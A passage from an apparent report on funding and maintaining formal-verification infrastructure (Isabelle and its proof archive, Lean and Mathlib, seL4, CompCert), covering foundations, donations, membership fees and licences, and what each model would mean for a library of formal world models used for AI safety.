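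Nobody adds up these hours for a whole release. In *AFP statistics*, Nipkow (2017) estimated that maintainers and authors modify about half the lines of an entry over time, though he could not remember exactly what the figure measured. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Isabelle's structured proofs make maintenance easier by limiting how far the effects of a change spread, and its automatic proof search helps maintainers fix proofs they did not write.

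Lean has better counts of how many projects break in an upgrade. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 projects that AI agents repair when new versions of Lean and its main library come out. One upgrade broke 100 of the 143 projects then in the archive, another broke 97 of 191, and a minor one broke three of 148. After the upgrade that broke 97, the agents' first repairs were not enough, and the archive needed further work before every project passed its checks. Isabelle's maintainers avoid such large batches of repairs by fixing entries after each change.

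### Leaving repairs to the authors

Rocq's developers once repaired other people's proofs too. From 1993, authors could hand over their work to a central collection, but they then lost the right to change it there. Authors who wanted to keep developing their proofs had to do so elsewhere, and the two copies could diverge. In 2014 the developers introduced a package index that leaves authors in control of their work. The index has since replaced the old collection and now gives access to thousands of packages.

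Authors often stop maintaining their Rocq packages after finishing a thesis or paper. Volunteers can then take over, and in 2022 about 30 people were maintaining around 60 projects this way. Rocq's developers test their changes against a selection of outside projects and send fixes to the maintainers of any that break. They also try to warn users one major version before removing a feature, to give them time to adapt.

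Eberl considers the full set of Rocq packages much bigger than Isabelle's archive, but notes that many packages duplicate each other or don't work together. Repairing Isabelle's entries centrally avoids much of this incompatibility but slows change, because even a small improvement to Isabelle can break many entries. The repairs also take effort that may benefit few people. Most entries in the archive aren't used by any other entry, and only 26 entries use the most popular one.

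A world-model library could combine the two methods. Its steward could repair a small core of models, such as those of the battery and the electrical connections, and leave specialised models to their authors. But neither method would cover everyone. Isabelle's developers cannot repair private proofs at companies such as Apple and Amazon, and a hospital might also keep its safety proof private. A maintainer also cannot repair a proof whose conclusion has become false, for example because somebody has corrected the battery's efficiency figure.

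### A used computer for €360

Academic money pays well for new ideas and for work that can earn a degree. Students can build useful infrastructure for a thesis, but maintaining it afterwards doesn't earn them another degree. *Big Math in Interactive Theorem Provers* (Huch, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Munich, includes a system that spreads the checking of Isabelle and the archive across several machines. Checking Isabelle and most of the archive used to take one or two hours even on a powerful server. With eight machines, Isabelle takes about ten minutes and most of the archive another 45. The archive's website redesign came from a master's thesis, and its style checker from a bachelor's thesis.

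New interfaces can attract money for similar reasons. The *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* offered ten weeks in 2026 to develop AI assistants for Isabelle users. That may be enough for a prototype, but interfaces need regular updates because the programs around them change. For example, Isabelle includes a version of the VS Code editor, which Wenzel had to update in November 2025 and October 2026.

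Ports, the versions of a program for different computers, are even harder to fund. Apple is phasing out the software that lets its newer machines run programs written for Intel chips, so Isabelle now needs separate versions for the two kinds of Mac. In *The future of macos vs. macos_arm*, Makarius (2026) reported spending €360 on a refurbished Mac mini to maintain the Intel version. He also had to rebuild several old programs that Isabelle uses, including one whose developers had long since moved on to a newer version.

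Tidying the library gets neglected in the same way. Authors often prove general lemmas that belong in Isabelle's main distribution and mark them with a note to move them later. Few people have permission to move them, and Paulson is the main one who regularly does. Material on polynomials in several variables is scattered across half a dozen entries about other subjects because nobody has found the time to gather it.

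### Two retirements

Paulson and Nipkow have retired, and the university in Munich has begun to withdraw its resources. In January 2025, Paulson (2025) told fellow developers in *An Isabelle Foundation?* that he had heard a suggestion that Isabelle would not survive much longer. He proposed a foundation that would collect money from companies and hire people. Amazon, which relies on Isabelle internally, had been pushing for one.

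The developers disagreed about how to set it up. Paulson favoured going through the Linux Foundation, as the seL4 project had done, and cited advice from June Andronick, who had experience with the seL4 Foundation. Wenzel and Huch preferred an independent organisation. Klein (2025), in *Fwd*, passed on Andronick's reply that she had not recommended the Linux Foundation route, and her warning that it brought constraints, particularly financial ones.

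Money from companies would solve only part of the problem. Paulson also wanted a new host university, because Cambridge and Munich had supplied the students and postdocs who became key developers. A foundation can hire experienced engineers, but they need somewhere to learn the system first. Maintainers of world models would also need somewhere to train, because they would have to understand both proof assistants and subjects such as batteries or epidemics.

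By September 2025 the developers still had no organisation to take over. Eberl asked who would host, maintain and pay for the infrastructure, and suggested a non-profit funded by companies that use Isabelle. Nipkow's group still existed but was due to close, and no institution was supporting Wenzel. The record of Huch's thesis, published in April 2026, lists the holder of the Munich chair as "N.N.", a German abbreviation for a post without a named holder.

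Work on Isabelle has continued in the meantime. Wenzel released a new version in December 2025, but mixed-up settings let its build command accept proofs marked "sorry". *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) announced a replacement in January. Developers were still testing changes on the Munich university's servers in July 2026, and Wenzel scheduled the next release for that October. The archive has gained more than 100 entries since Eberl asked who would pay for it.

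## Lean and Mathlib: philanthropy and a fixed-term organisation

Lean's developers have had a non-profit to employ them since July 2023, while Isabelle's are still looking for one. The non-profit has about 20 full-time staff and is funded mainly by donations. Its five-year term ends in August 2028. A separate team, which also started with a donor's money, supports Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

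### Focused research organisations

Lean's non-profit is a focused research organisation (FRO), which hires a full-time team for a fixed term to build one piece of scientific infrastructure. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in a 2020 policy memo. A year later Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, an American non-profit that has since launched ten FROs in fields such as brain mapping and ocean chemistry.

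Marblestone and Gamick think some shared tools go unbuilt because no existing institution has a good reason to build them. Their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* argues that universities generally don't provide the engineering teamwork such tools require. Companies have teams of engineers, but their investors want something to sell. Convergent Research's *Get involved* adds that government laboratories can be slow to take up new opportunities, and that programmes modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency, divide the work among teams at existing organisations. ARIA runs *Safeguarded AI* in much this way, which may be partly why nobody has overall charge of the libraries its teams produce.

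A Convergent FRO has 10 to 30 staff and $20m to $50m to spend over three to seven years. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview on the Federation of American Scientists' site, Rodriques recalls that the original proposal was for funders to commit five years' money at the start, and for the FRO then to close or turn into something else. Convergent asks each team to plan early for a permanent home, which could be a foundation, a government body or a company.

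Convergent is the parent organisation of its FROs. Before a launch, it helps the founders plan, budget and raise money. Afterwards, it deals with funders, provides some personnel services and sits on the boards. When a Mathlib user remarked that it must be nice to have help with payroll and legal questions, the mathematician Patrick Massot replied that it was "100% required", because nobody in the community was competent to do such work or willing to learn (Massot (2025), in *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*). The people who build a library of world models will probably be just as reluctant to do this work.

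These are good reasons to pay a team to build something, but they support a fixed term less well for a proof assistant, which needs maintenance for as long as anyone uses it.

### From two developers to twenty

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft Research. For several years the only other person adding code was Sebastian Ullrich, who had started as a visiting master's student. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Convergent approached the pair in autumn 2021, a week after the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20m for a centre devoted to Lean.

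Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) thanked Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin for their donations. Simons gave $5m. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that Lean had been a research project until then, but its growing number of users had begun to expect a better product. He said, "Without this money, it would be impossible to run."

In its first year, the FRO hired eleven people, launched a registry of Lean packages and a tool for writing documentation, and merged 1,545 pull requests. Monthly active users rose by 49%, university courses using Lean by 89% and packages by 372%. In its review of the year, the FRO also acknowledged that the reference manual was unfinished, that new users had waited too long for help, and that Mathlib had performance problems and a backlog of technical debt.

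In the second year the team put more effort into Mathlib and speed. It replaced Lean's old compiler in June 2025 and released "grind", a command that proves many routine steps automatically, in August. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by January 2026, opening the whole of Mathlib took 3 gigabytes of memory instead of 6. The largest single speed-up of 2025 came mostly from outside the team. It cut the work of building Mathlib by 9.7%, and 8.1 points of that came from one external contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid.

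The third year's plans slipped more. In its roadmap for August 2025 to July 2026, the Lean FRO promised a nearly final version of the standard library, an automatic code formatter and a new notation for verifying programs. The next roadmap still lists the formatter and the notation as unfinished, and in it the FRO promises only to bring basic parts of the standard library close to a stable form. The compiler changes that would let programs use memory more efficiently have also been delayed, and coding is due to start in 2027.

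Delays of a few months are normal in software, but these affect everyone who maintains a Lean library, because unfinished foundations mean more breaking changes. Lean had 12 releases in 2025, many more than Isabelle, and the broken projects in Ilin's archive give an idea of the repairs this pace can require. In January de Moura promised that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library, and that breaking changes would be rare afterwards. An organisation with a five-year term has good reason to make its big changes while it still has the engineers, but people it doesn't employ have to do much of the repair work.

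Lean has become popular. De Moura reported more than 90,000 installations of its extension for the VS Code editor in January 2026. By June the Lean FRO counted 143,000, plus 107,000 from a second extension store, and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories that depended on Lean. Installation counts include people who tried Lean once and gave up, so the first year's count of monthly active users was a better measure.

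It is also hard to say how much of the growth the FRO caused. Volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4, the current version, in the month the FRO began. A year later Google DeepMind used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several AI start-ups have since built their products on it. But those companies needed a proof assistant that worked on a large scale, and two people would have struggled to provide one.

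### Ten million dollars from one donor

In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10m. Half went to the Lean FRO and half to Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

The FRO's $5m pays for a three-year project to make Lean easier to use. The plans include an environment that runs in a web browser and a way of writing papers that mix ordinary prose with checked proofs. One principal engineer and four senior engineers are doing the work, at about $333,000 per engineer per year if the gift has to cover all their costs. Mathematicians may well benefit but, like much of the German agency's money, the gift pays for new features. Somebody will have to maintain them after the project ends, which is about when the FRO's five-year term also ends.

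The other $5m was used to set up the Mathlib Initiative, which began work in September 2025. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit that designs and runs programmes for donors, hosts it. Oliver Nash, who leads the initiative with Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, said in the discussion with Massot that it is legally a Renaissance programme. It can stay one indefinitely or become an independent non-profit. Mathlib's existing maintainers keep the final say over the library.

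Few donors have paid for this kind of work on a formal library. The Mathlib Initiative's roadmap for its first year assigned a paid team of research mathematicians to the review queue, and included improvements to documentation and to tools for extracting AI training data. It also addressed a problem that no single project could solve. Projects built on Mathlib update to new versions on their own schedules, so a third project often can't use two of them together. World-model libraries would have the same problem. If the battery model used one version of a shared library and the epidemic model used another, an engineer could not combine them in a proof about the hospital until someone had made them compatible.

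At $333,000 a year per person, the gift would pay five people for three years. Unlike the FRO, the initiative has no fixed closing date, but it will need another gift before long, from the same donor or another.

XTX Markets is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs. The first round supported 29 projects from an $18m commitment, an average of about $620,000 each if they received all of it. In March 2026 Renaissance announced another $13.5m, with $10.5m for a new round of grants and $3m for smaller awards and other activities. Grants range from $100,000 to $1m and last 12 to 24 months. According to Renaissance's *AI for Math Fund*, recipients must make their code, data and results openly available.

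By de Moura's count, 14 of the first projects involve Lean. One, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is connecting Mathlib to a large database of number theory. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a grant for AI assistants that work with Isabelle. The fund invites exploratory ideas, new features and upgrades, and an upgrade could include some overdue maintenance. But the grants last two years at most, so they will mainly add to the software that needs maintaining.

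Gerko and XTX have committed $41.5m between them to Lean, Mathlib and AI for mathematics. That is about 17 times the ALEXANDRIA grant, and it came without the years of negotiation that a public programme on that scale would need. If they lost interest, though, they would probably be hard to replace quickly.

### What follows August 2028

The plan for the end of the FRO's term has been the same from the start, at least when anybody has mentioned it.

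| Date | Source | What would follow the five-year term |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Lean FRO, first roadmap | Self-sufficiency and a foundation like those of Rust and Linux |
| August 2024 | Lean FRO, second roadmap | The same |
| August 2025 | Lean FRO, third roadmap | No mention |
| January 2026 | de Moura, talk | Lean must support itself by August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation |
| June 2026 | Simons Foundation, article | The FRO will disband and become a non-profit foundation |
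| September 2026 | Lean FRO, fourth roadmap | No mention |

None of these sources gives a budget for the foundation or identifies who will fund it. The first roadmap included a promise to develop strategies for long-term funding. The Lean FRO's review a year later reported that donors had given enough to put Lean on "a strong path towards self-sufficiency", though donations are themselves outside support.

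The Lean FRO's newest roadmap runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The team says it stopped planning a year at a time because the field is changing too quickly. Shorter plans are sensible for engineering. For example, users have often asked for a debugger, but the team has decided not to build one because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. But finding permanent income takes longer than six months, and the FRO's term ends after three more roadmaps of this length.

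The same document refers to "customers", who have asked for Lean to include the tools that AI agents use to work with it. The team intends to turn those tools into a product. The document does not identify the customers or give any prices, so they may be companies that use Lean for free. Selling is still possible, since Convergent Research's *About FROs* lists selling products and services as a non-profit among the ways an FRO can continue, along with an endowment and a licence to a company.

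The foundation would need roughly $6.7m a year to employ twenty people at the $333,000 each that Gerko's gift allows. That may be a little high, since the gift pays for senior staff, but it falls within the $4m to $10m a year that Convergent's usual budget would provide over five years. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would have to be about $167m to cover this. Convergent had raised less than $400m for all its work by July 2025.

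The Rust and Linux foundations are not very close models either. Companies employ most Linux developers directly, and the Rust Foundation's fund supports only a few maintainers. A similar Lean Foundation could pay for servers, events and a few maintainers, while Amazon, Google and the AI start-ups employed most of the developers. De Moura already works for Amazon Web Services. Lean would probably survive, but tasks that no company needed would again depend on volunteers.

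Keeping the whole team together would take about ten companies paying $670,000 a year each. That is more plausible than it was in 2023. According to Lean FRO's history, Harmonic, a start-up whose AI proves theorems in Lean, made a first donation in February 2026. In July Amazon announced the largest single donation the FRO had received. The history doesn't include the amount, but it must be more than the $5m that Simons and Gerko each gave. Amazon is behaving like the large user in the example of the 20 firms.

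Donations of this kind still leave the FRO some way from self-sufficiency, because the donors can stop. Firms could instead commit to several years of membership, and the FRO would be in a stronger position to ask for this now, with 20 engineers at work, than in the summer of 2028. Marblestone and Gamick write that FROs have to work hard to compete with the big technology companies for some highly paid staff. Every AI mathematics company wants to use Lean, so engineers who know it could leave for other jobs before August 2028 rather than wait to find out whether the FRO will still employ them.

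### An FRO that has moved on

Little evidence exists on how FROs end. Marblestone told FAS that a small number had become new non-profits, but did not name them. Most published accounts come from people who run or fund FROs. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* describes a research project on whether the model would suit Britain, but Convergent's British arm is a partner in the project.

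The clearest case is Cultivarium, one of Convergent's early FROs, which makes tools for growing and engineering unusual microbes. Watertown Bio's *Cultivarium Selected for UK Frontier Research Contractor Program* reports that in late 2025 it joined a programme that ARIA and Renaissance Philanthropy had set up to develop contractors for ARIA's research. Cultivarium is staying in Massachusetts. Convergent still listed it among its FROs the following spring, so it may be leaving Convergent gradually.

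Contract research could keep a team like Cultivarium's together after its first donors leave. It suits a laboratory whose skills other programmes need. The drawback for a steward of shared tools is that clients pay for answers to their own questions, so the team can maintain its existing tools only in the time left over.

Lean has one advantage over Cultivarium in that rich companies depend on it every day. Convergent will also be under new management when the change comes. Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* announces that Marblestone will step down as chief executive on 1 December 2026 and become an adviser.

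### An FRO for world models

ARIA has already paid Convergent to look for new FROs in Britain. Marblestone and Gamick report that they received nearly 100 applications, in areas including mathematics for safe AI, and chose five teams for a six-month residency. They expected at least one FRO to result.

An FRO would suit building a world-model library. Battery engineers, epidemiologists and proof specialists would work in one team for several years, which neither a university department nor a company is likely to arrange. One person would be responsible for making the models fit together, and the team could refuse work that it couldn't maintain. Twenty people hired for the purpose would get much further in five years than researchers funded by 40 small grants with the same total budget.

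Funding a library of formal models in its sixth year would be harder than funding Lean. AI companies support Lean because their systems write proofs in it, and other donors support it because they love mathematics. Both groups have much less reason to pay somebody to recheck how a battery performs at −15 °C. Grid operators and hospitals do have a reason, but they will not depend on the library until it has existed for some time, and an FRO's term could be over by then.

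The founders could allow for this in the first budget. If an FRO with $30m set aside $5m, it could employ five maintainers for three years after the main team left, at the same cost per person as Gerko's engineers. The library would be smaller as a result, but it would still work, and its first users would have until the eighth year to decide what it was worth to them.

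## seL4 and CompCert: membership fees and commercial licences

Donors have paid for most of the work on Lean, but two older pieces of verified software, seL4 and CompCert, get regular money from companies that use them. seL4, the core of an operating system, is free for everyone, and companies that want to support it pay membership fees to a foundation. CompCert, a compiler, is free for research and teaching, but businesses must buy a licence. Both began as publicly funded research.

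### What the proofs cover

Programmers call the core of an operating system its kernel, though it has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant. It controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. seL4 has only 10,000 to 15,000 lines of code and leaves jobs such as managing files to programs that run on top of it. Its developers wrote a specification of what it should do, then used Isabelle to prove that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. If Beh stands for the set of all possible behaviours,

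$$\mathrm{Beh}(\text{C code}) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(\text{specification}).$$

Later proofs show that seL4 prevents one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. For example, an attacker who takes over a car's music player can't use it to reach the brakes, as long as the car's engineers gave the player no access to them.

CompCert translates C programs into assembly code, which is close to the instructions a processor runs. An error in a compiler can make a correct program go wrong. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria proved in Rocq that CompCert doesn't introduce such errors. If it translates a program S into assembly code T, and S avoids operations that the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero, then

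$$\mathrm{Beh}(T) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(S).$$

When CompCert compiles a program, anything an engineer has proved about every behaviour of the source program also holds for the compiled program. MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, has used CompCert for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power stations.

Both theorems are about an exact piece of code, so even a one-line change to seL4 means checking the proof again.

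### CSIRO pulls out

The Trustworthy Systems team finished the first seL4 proof in July 2009 at NICTA, an Australian research institute that depended on public money. The team released the code and proofs as open source five years later. In 2015 the national science agency, CSIRO, absorbed NICTA and put the team into its digital division, Data61. In April 2020 the team set up the seL4 Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation. Gernot Heiser, who founded the team and chairs the foundation, later said the main motive was the danger of depending on a single organisation.

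CSIRO announced in May 2021 that it would no longer maintain the team behind seL4. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* quotes a spokesperson who called the field mature and "well supported outside the organisation". CSIRO wanted to spend more on artificial intelligence. In June, its chief executive, Larry Marshall, also told the Senate that because seL4 was mature and open source, he found it hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it or derive a national benefit. microkerneldude's *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021), a post on Heiser's blog, reproduces his explanation.

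Heiser disputed nearly all of this. The team had already produced several start-ups, and the Australian army was using communication devices built on seL4. Marshall had also complained that the technology was in two billion mobile devices but earned no continuing royalties. Heiser replied that those devices contained an older kernel. A spin-off, Open Kernel Labs, had commercialised that kernel before the American defence contractor General Dynamics bought the company in 2012.

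Marshall's worry has some merit, even if the details were wrong. A public agency that gives software away can't easily show its own taxpayers how they benefited, and some of the keenest users of seL4 were Chinese carmakers. ARIA, a British agency with an open-source programme, may also have to explain how its libraries benefit British taxpayers.

microkerneldude's *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021) lists unfinished projects that still needed money, including a proof for multicore processors. CSIRO had returned a US Air Force grant for research on preventing programs from leaking secrets through the timing of their actions.

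### From 38 people to 22

The team had been shrinking for some time. It had 38 people in January 2020, 34 of them at CSIRO, and 26 a year later (Heiser 2022, *The seL4 Foundation*). About a dozen were left by the time of the announcement, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. The leaders of the verification work had already resigned. Andronick (2021) told the seL4 community at the start of April that they were starting a company to verify critical software. That company, Proofcraft, now does much of the proof work on seL4.

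The University of New South Wales (UNSW), where Heiser is a professor, agreed to pay the remaining staff until the end of the year. This gave Heiser time to find other contracts. By January 2022 the team had 22 people, all at the university. Of these, 13 had stayed on and nine were new. Ten former members had moved to other organisations that worked on seL4, and ten had left the field. (These figures leave five of the original 38 unaccounted for.)

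The team no longer had a monopoly on expertise, which had some advantages. People who left Trustworthy Systems had usually stopped working on seL4, but now several companies employed somebody who understood it. However, it takes years to learn to change verified code safely, and Heiser thought the shortage of qualified people was the main obstacle to growth.

In May 2021 Heiser said that the foundation ensured seL4's survival. Eight months later he called CSIRO's withdrawal a "near-death experience" and said that without the university's money the team would have dispersed completely, which might have been fatal. The foundation's accounts support his later statement. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 4th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2021), it had $82,346 to spend in April 2021, which would not have paid one experienced engineer for a year.

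The crisis brought in members, much as Heartbleed brought in money for OpenSSL. By June the foundation had new applications, two of them for its most expensive membership, and a $30,000 donation from Ghost Locomotion, a self-driving company. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 5th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2021) forecast that the foundation would have $261,901 available by December. Heiser still expected the foundation to provide only 4% of seL4's funding in 2022, with 15% coming through the university team and 81% from a group of companies that was still forming.

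CSIRO had hosted the test machines, and while they were being moved to the university, developers were less able to test changes before accepting them, which helped to delay a release. The foundation appealed for donations to pay for the move. A new library could avoid this if its steward owned or rented the test machines from the start, using an account that doesn't belong to the research funder.

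### What a membership fee buys

Using seL4 doesn't require membership of the seL4 Foundation. According to the foundation's *Become a Member*, membership fees pay for running the proofs and the full set of tests at each code change, as well as for test hardware, advice on mailing lists, some development and an annual conference.

Rerunning the proofs turns out to be one of the cheaper items. The seL4 Foundation's *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025) include a revised budget for 2025:

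| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two contracts for technical and community support | $200,000 |
| Chief executive, project coordinator and a reserve for their costs | $138,600 |
| Conference | $90,000 |
| Cloud computing, test hardware and its upkeep | $19,000 |
| Mail, web hosting and contingency | $6,000 |
| Total | $453,600 |

One of the support contracts covers tests and pull requests, so the $19,000 isn't the full cost of keeping the proofs working. Still, the foundation spends far more on people than on machines, and a library of world models probably would too.

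seL4's proofs don't cover its performance. In December 2025 the foundation's technical committee discussed a change that had made some operations look 50% slower in benchmarks. Most of the slowdown came from how the benchmark was set up, but nobody on the project had noticed the figures for months, until they appeared in a research paper. The proofs also leave out some configurations and code. The developers audited these for version 17.0.0, released in 2026, and fixed several problems that the AI company Anthropic had reported.

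Membership fees rarely cover new proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *9th Meeting of the seL4 Technical Steering Committee* (2025), the same committee considered what seL4 should do when a program asks to put a page of memory at an address that already holds one. seL4 refuses the request on RISC-V processors but replaces the old page on other processor families. The committee agreed that refusing would be better everywhere, perhaps with some exceptions, but the change would need substantial proof work and nobody had money for it, so the members put off the decision. Unlike an ordinary software project, a verified library may keep a design its maintainers dislike because they can't afford the proofs for a better one.

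Larger proofs depend on outside contracts. In 2021 Heiser wrote that work was under way to verify a version of seL4 that can guarantee processor time to urgent tasks, such as braking, while less important programs run alongside. Proofcraft finished the main proof for RISC-V in 2026 and will adapt it to 64-bit Arm processors under a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Who pays, and whether it is enough

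Unlike other users, members can vote, advertise themselves as approved suppliers and attend events at a discount. These are the kind of separate rewards that Olson thought a large group needed. A member that doesn't pay its invoice on time loses its vote at once and its membership after about three months (seL4 International, 2025), but it can still use seL4.

The fees have brought in less than the foundation hoped. It first budgeted for about $395,000 in members' fees in 2025, then lowered that to $275,000, or $250,250 after the Linux Foundation took 9%. With income from the conference, the foundation expected to receive just under $300,000 and spend about $155,000 more than that, which it could do because it had started the year with $534,431 in reserve.

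The $275,000 would pay for about two of the reviewers in the 20-firm example, who cost £100,000 each. That is very little for software that runs in defence equipment and air traffic communications, though companies also contribute through contracts and their employees' time.

Much of the seL4 Foundation's membership income depends on a few large members. A premium membership cost $100,000, equal to 36% of what all members paid in 2025. The foundation's *Governing Board* gives each premium member a seat, and in mid-2026 NIO, a Chinese electric car maker, held the only one. At the foundation's new rates, it would take five general members with 500 to 4,999 employees each to replace one premium member's fee.

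Heiser reported in *seL4 Update* (2023) that Google, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and three others had joined the seL4 Foundation within about a year, and that three members had left. The three others, a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, the Australian National University and the American non-profit Riverside Research, are associate members, who pay nothing. Riverside had bought Cog Systems, one of the foundation's founding members. Two companies, Neutrality and Gapfruit, have joined in 2026. The current total is unclear because the foundation hasn't updated its public list since it began moving its members to a new organisation.

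### Leaving the Linux Foundation

The new organisation is seL4 International, a non-profit association in Switzerland. Its board took its first decisions in November 2025, and members were due to transfer around the start of 2026. Andronick explained the move in *seL4 Foundation Update*. Every paying member of the seL4 Foundation also had to join the Linux Foundation, which very few had any other reason to do, and the double fee made it harder to recruit and keep members. There was also the 9% administration charge. These are probably the financial constraints that Andronick warned Isabelle's developers about.

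A company with 500 to 4,999 employees used to pay $35,000 a year, of which $20,000 was for seL4 and $15,000 for the Linux Foundation. The administration charge took $1,800 of the seL4 fee, so the project received $18,200. Under the new rules the company pays 20,000 Swiss francs, or $24,559 at the June 2025 exchange rate. It saves $10,441, and seL4 gets $6,359 more.

| Employees | Old total fee | Reached seL4 | New fee | In dollars |
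|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or more | $50,000 | $27,300 | CHF 35,000 | $42,979 |
| 500–4,999 | $35,000 | $18,200 | CHF 20,000 | $24,559 |
| 100–499 | $20,000 | $9,100 | CHF 10,000 | $12,280 |
| 21–99 | $8,000 | $2,730 | CHF 4,000 | $4,912 |
| 1–20 | $8,000 | $2,730 | CHF 2,500 | $3,070 |

The smallest companies had the worst deal, since only about a third of their money went to the software they wanted to support. The new fees were still in force in August 2026. Premium members now pay CHF 100,000, a little more than before. Any company that stays in the Linux Foundation for its own reasons also pays a little more than before.

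seL4 doesn't keep the whole difference, because it now has to buy or provide the services its host used to supply. The board thought the extra revenue would cover them. It also set aside $25,000 for legal and tax advice, though by November 2025 it no longer expected to spend that in the same year.

Starting under an established host was probably still the right choice for the seL4 Foundation in 2020. Its founding proposal, *Key Principles*, relied on the Linux Foundation for a legal structure, standard rules and somebody to hold the money, which a group of researchers would have taken much longer to arrange themselves. But moving out has been slow. During 2026 the old project will spend the money it left with the Linux Foundation, and then close. A Linux Foundation company still owned the seL4 trademark when the new association published its first minutes. The trademark matters because the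 foundation uses it to tell buyers which versions the proofs cover. A steward that starts under a host should agree at the outset how it can leave with its name and money.

### CompCert's two licences

Under a 2014 agreement, Inria lets AbsInt, a German company that makes tools for checking safety-critical software, sell CompCert. The software is dual-licensed, meaning it is free for some uses and requires a fee for others. Inria and AbsInt share the copyright. CompCert has never had a membership scheme.

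CompCert's free licence allows education, research, personal use and evaluation, but forbids using the software for "any activities which purpose is to procure a commercial gain". Users may modify CompCert for academic research, but any modified version they distribute must carry the same terms. They get no warranty, and Inria doesn't promise support or updates. Anybody can read the code, but CompCert's *Downloads* page states that the software is not free software.

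Some of CompCert's files are also available under a more generous licence, the GNU Lesser General Public License. It permits commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a changed version of those files to share the changes. These files include the parser, which reads C programs, the mathematical definitions of C and several of the languages that CompCert uses between C and assembly, general libraries, and descriptions of the processors. They don't include most of the steps that translate and optimise a program, or the proofs of those steps.

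Other researchers and companies can use CompCert's definition of C to specify what a program means and prove things about it. The Verified Software Toolchain, a set of tools begun at Princeton for verifying C programs, uses the definition this way. A company needs a paid licence only for the compiler itself.

Paying customers get support, maintenance and training, according to AbsInt's *Try CompCert now*. They can also get Valex, which the academic version lacks. CompCert's public proof stops at assembly code. Other programs then turn that code into the file that a processor runs, and Valex checks that they did so correctly. A safety engineer would want this check, and AbsInt charges for it. AbsInt gives prices only on request, so outsiders can't tell how much the licences bring in.

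Leroy is still CompCert's lead developer, and AbsInt contributes to the work. The latest public version, 3.16, came out in September 2025 and works with Rocq 8.15 to 9.0. Like Lean and Isabelle, CompCert depends heavily on one person, but AbsInt's customers give the company a reason to employ others who understand CompCert.

### What researchers can reuse

CompCert's non-commercial licence hasn't prevented academic forks. Researchers at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, develop Chamois, a version with more optimisations, and a group at Yale has extended the proofs to programs whose parts are compiled separately. These groups can publish their code and exchange ideas with Leroy.

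Researchers who improve CompCert, such as those at Verimag, can't make their work available to industry on their own. A carmaker that wants to use one of Verimag's optimisations needs permission from CompCert's owners to use the rest of the compiler. Any company may sell a modified version of seL4 if it follows the open-source licence, and several companies sell support for seL4.

University researchers can also have trouble telling whether their use is commercial. Suppose a laboratory compiles a controller with CompCert for a project sponsored by a battery manufacturer. The laboratory is doing research, but the manufacturer hopes to profit from it, and the licence forbids activities that aim at commercial gain for others. The researchers would have to ask Inria or a lawyer whether the licence allows their use, and some will choose another compiler instead.

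Mixing code from different projects is harder still. The General Public License, which covers seL4's code, requires anyone who distributes a combined work to let people use all of it commercially, but CompCert's free licence forbids commercial use. Nobody could lawfully distribute a work that combined restricted parts of CompCert with code under the General Public License unless the copyright owners agreed. A few restricted components could therefore make a whole library of models difficult to share.

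### Charging for a library of models

In the example of the 20 firms, charging everyone the same fee shut out the university laboratory. A dual licence like CompCert's would let the laboratory in and still charge the firms. With a foundation like seL4's, the firms could use everything without paying, so the steward would have to rely on goodwill and members-only benefits. In theory, dual licensing is clearly better at raising money.

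Dual licensing would work less well if outsiders need to check safety claims. An insurer that reruns a hospital's proof does so for commercial reasons, as does an AI company that checks whether a competitor's system is safe. CompCert's licence allows evaluation but doesn't make clear whether that includes evaluating somebody else's product. A dual licence for world models should explicitly allow anyone to inspect the models and rerun any proof, and charge only those who use the models to design or operate something.

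The steward would also need the right to sell everything in the library. Inria and AbsInt can license CompCert because they own it. A battery library might have contributions from 50 universities, manufacturers and grid operators, and each would have to sign an agreement letting the steward sell what it contributed. Some would refuse, especially if they were contributing for free. The Modelica Association's contributors also sign an agreement, but they know everyone will be able to use the result.

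AI makes it harder for the steward of a model library to copy CompCert's practice of giving away definitions and charging for proofs. If AI systems can write proofs cheaply, a competitor could take the free definitions and write its own compiler and proofs without buying a licence. The steward would be trying to sell proofs as they become cheaper to produce, while giving away the definitions, which take the most expert work, such as checking that 0.9 is really the lowest efficiency of a battery.

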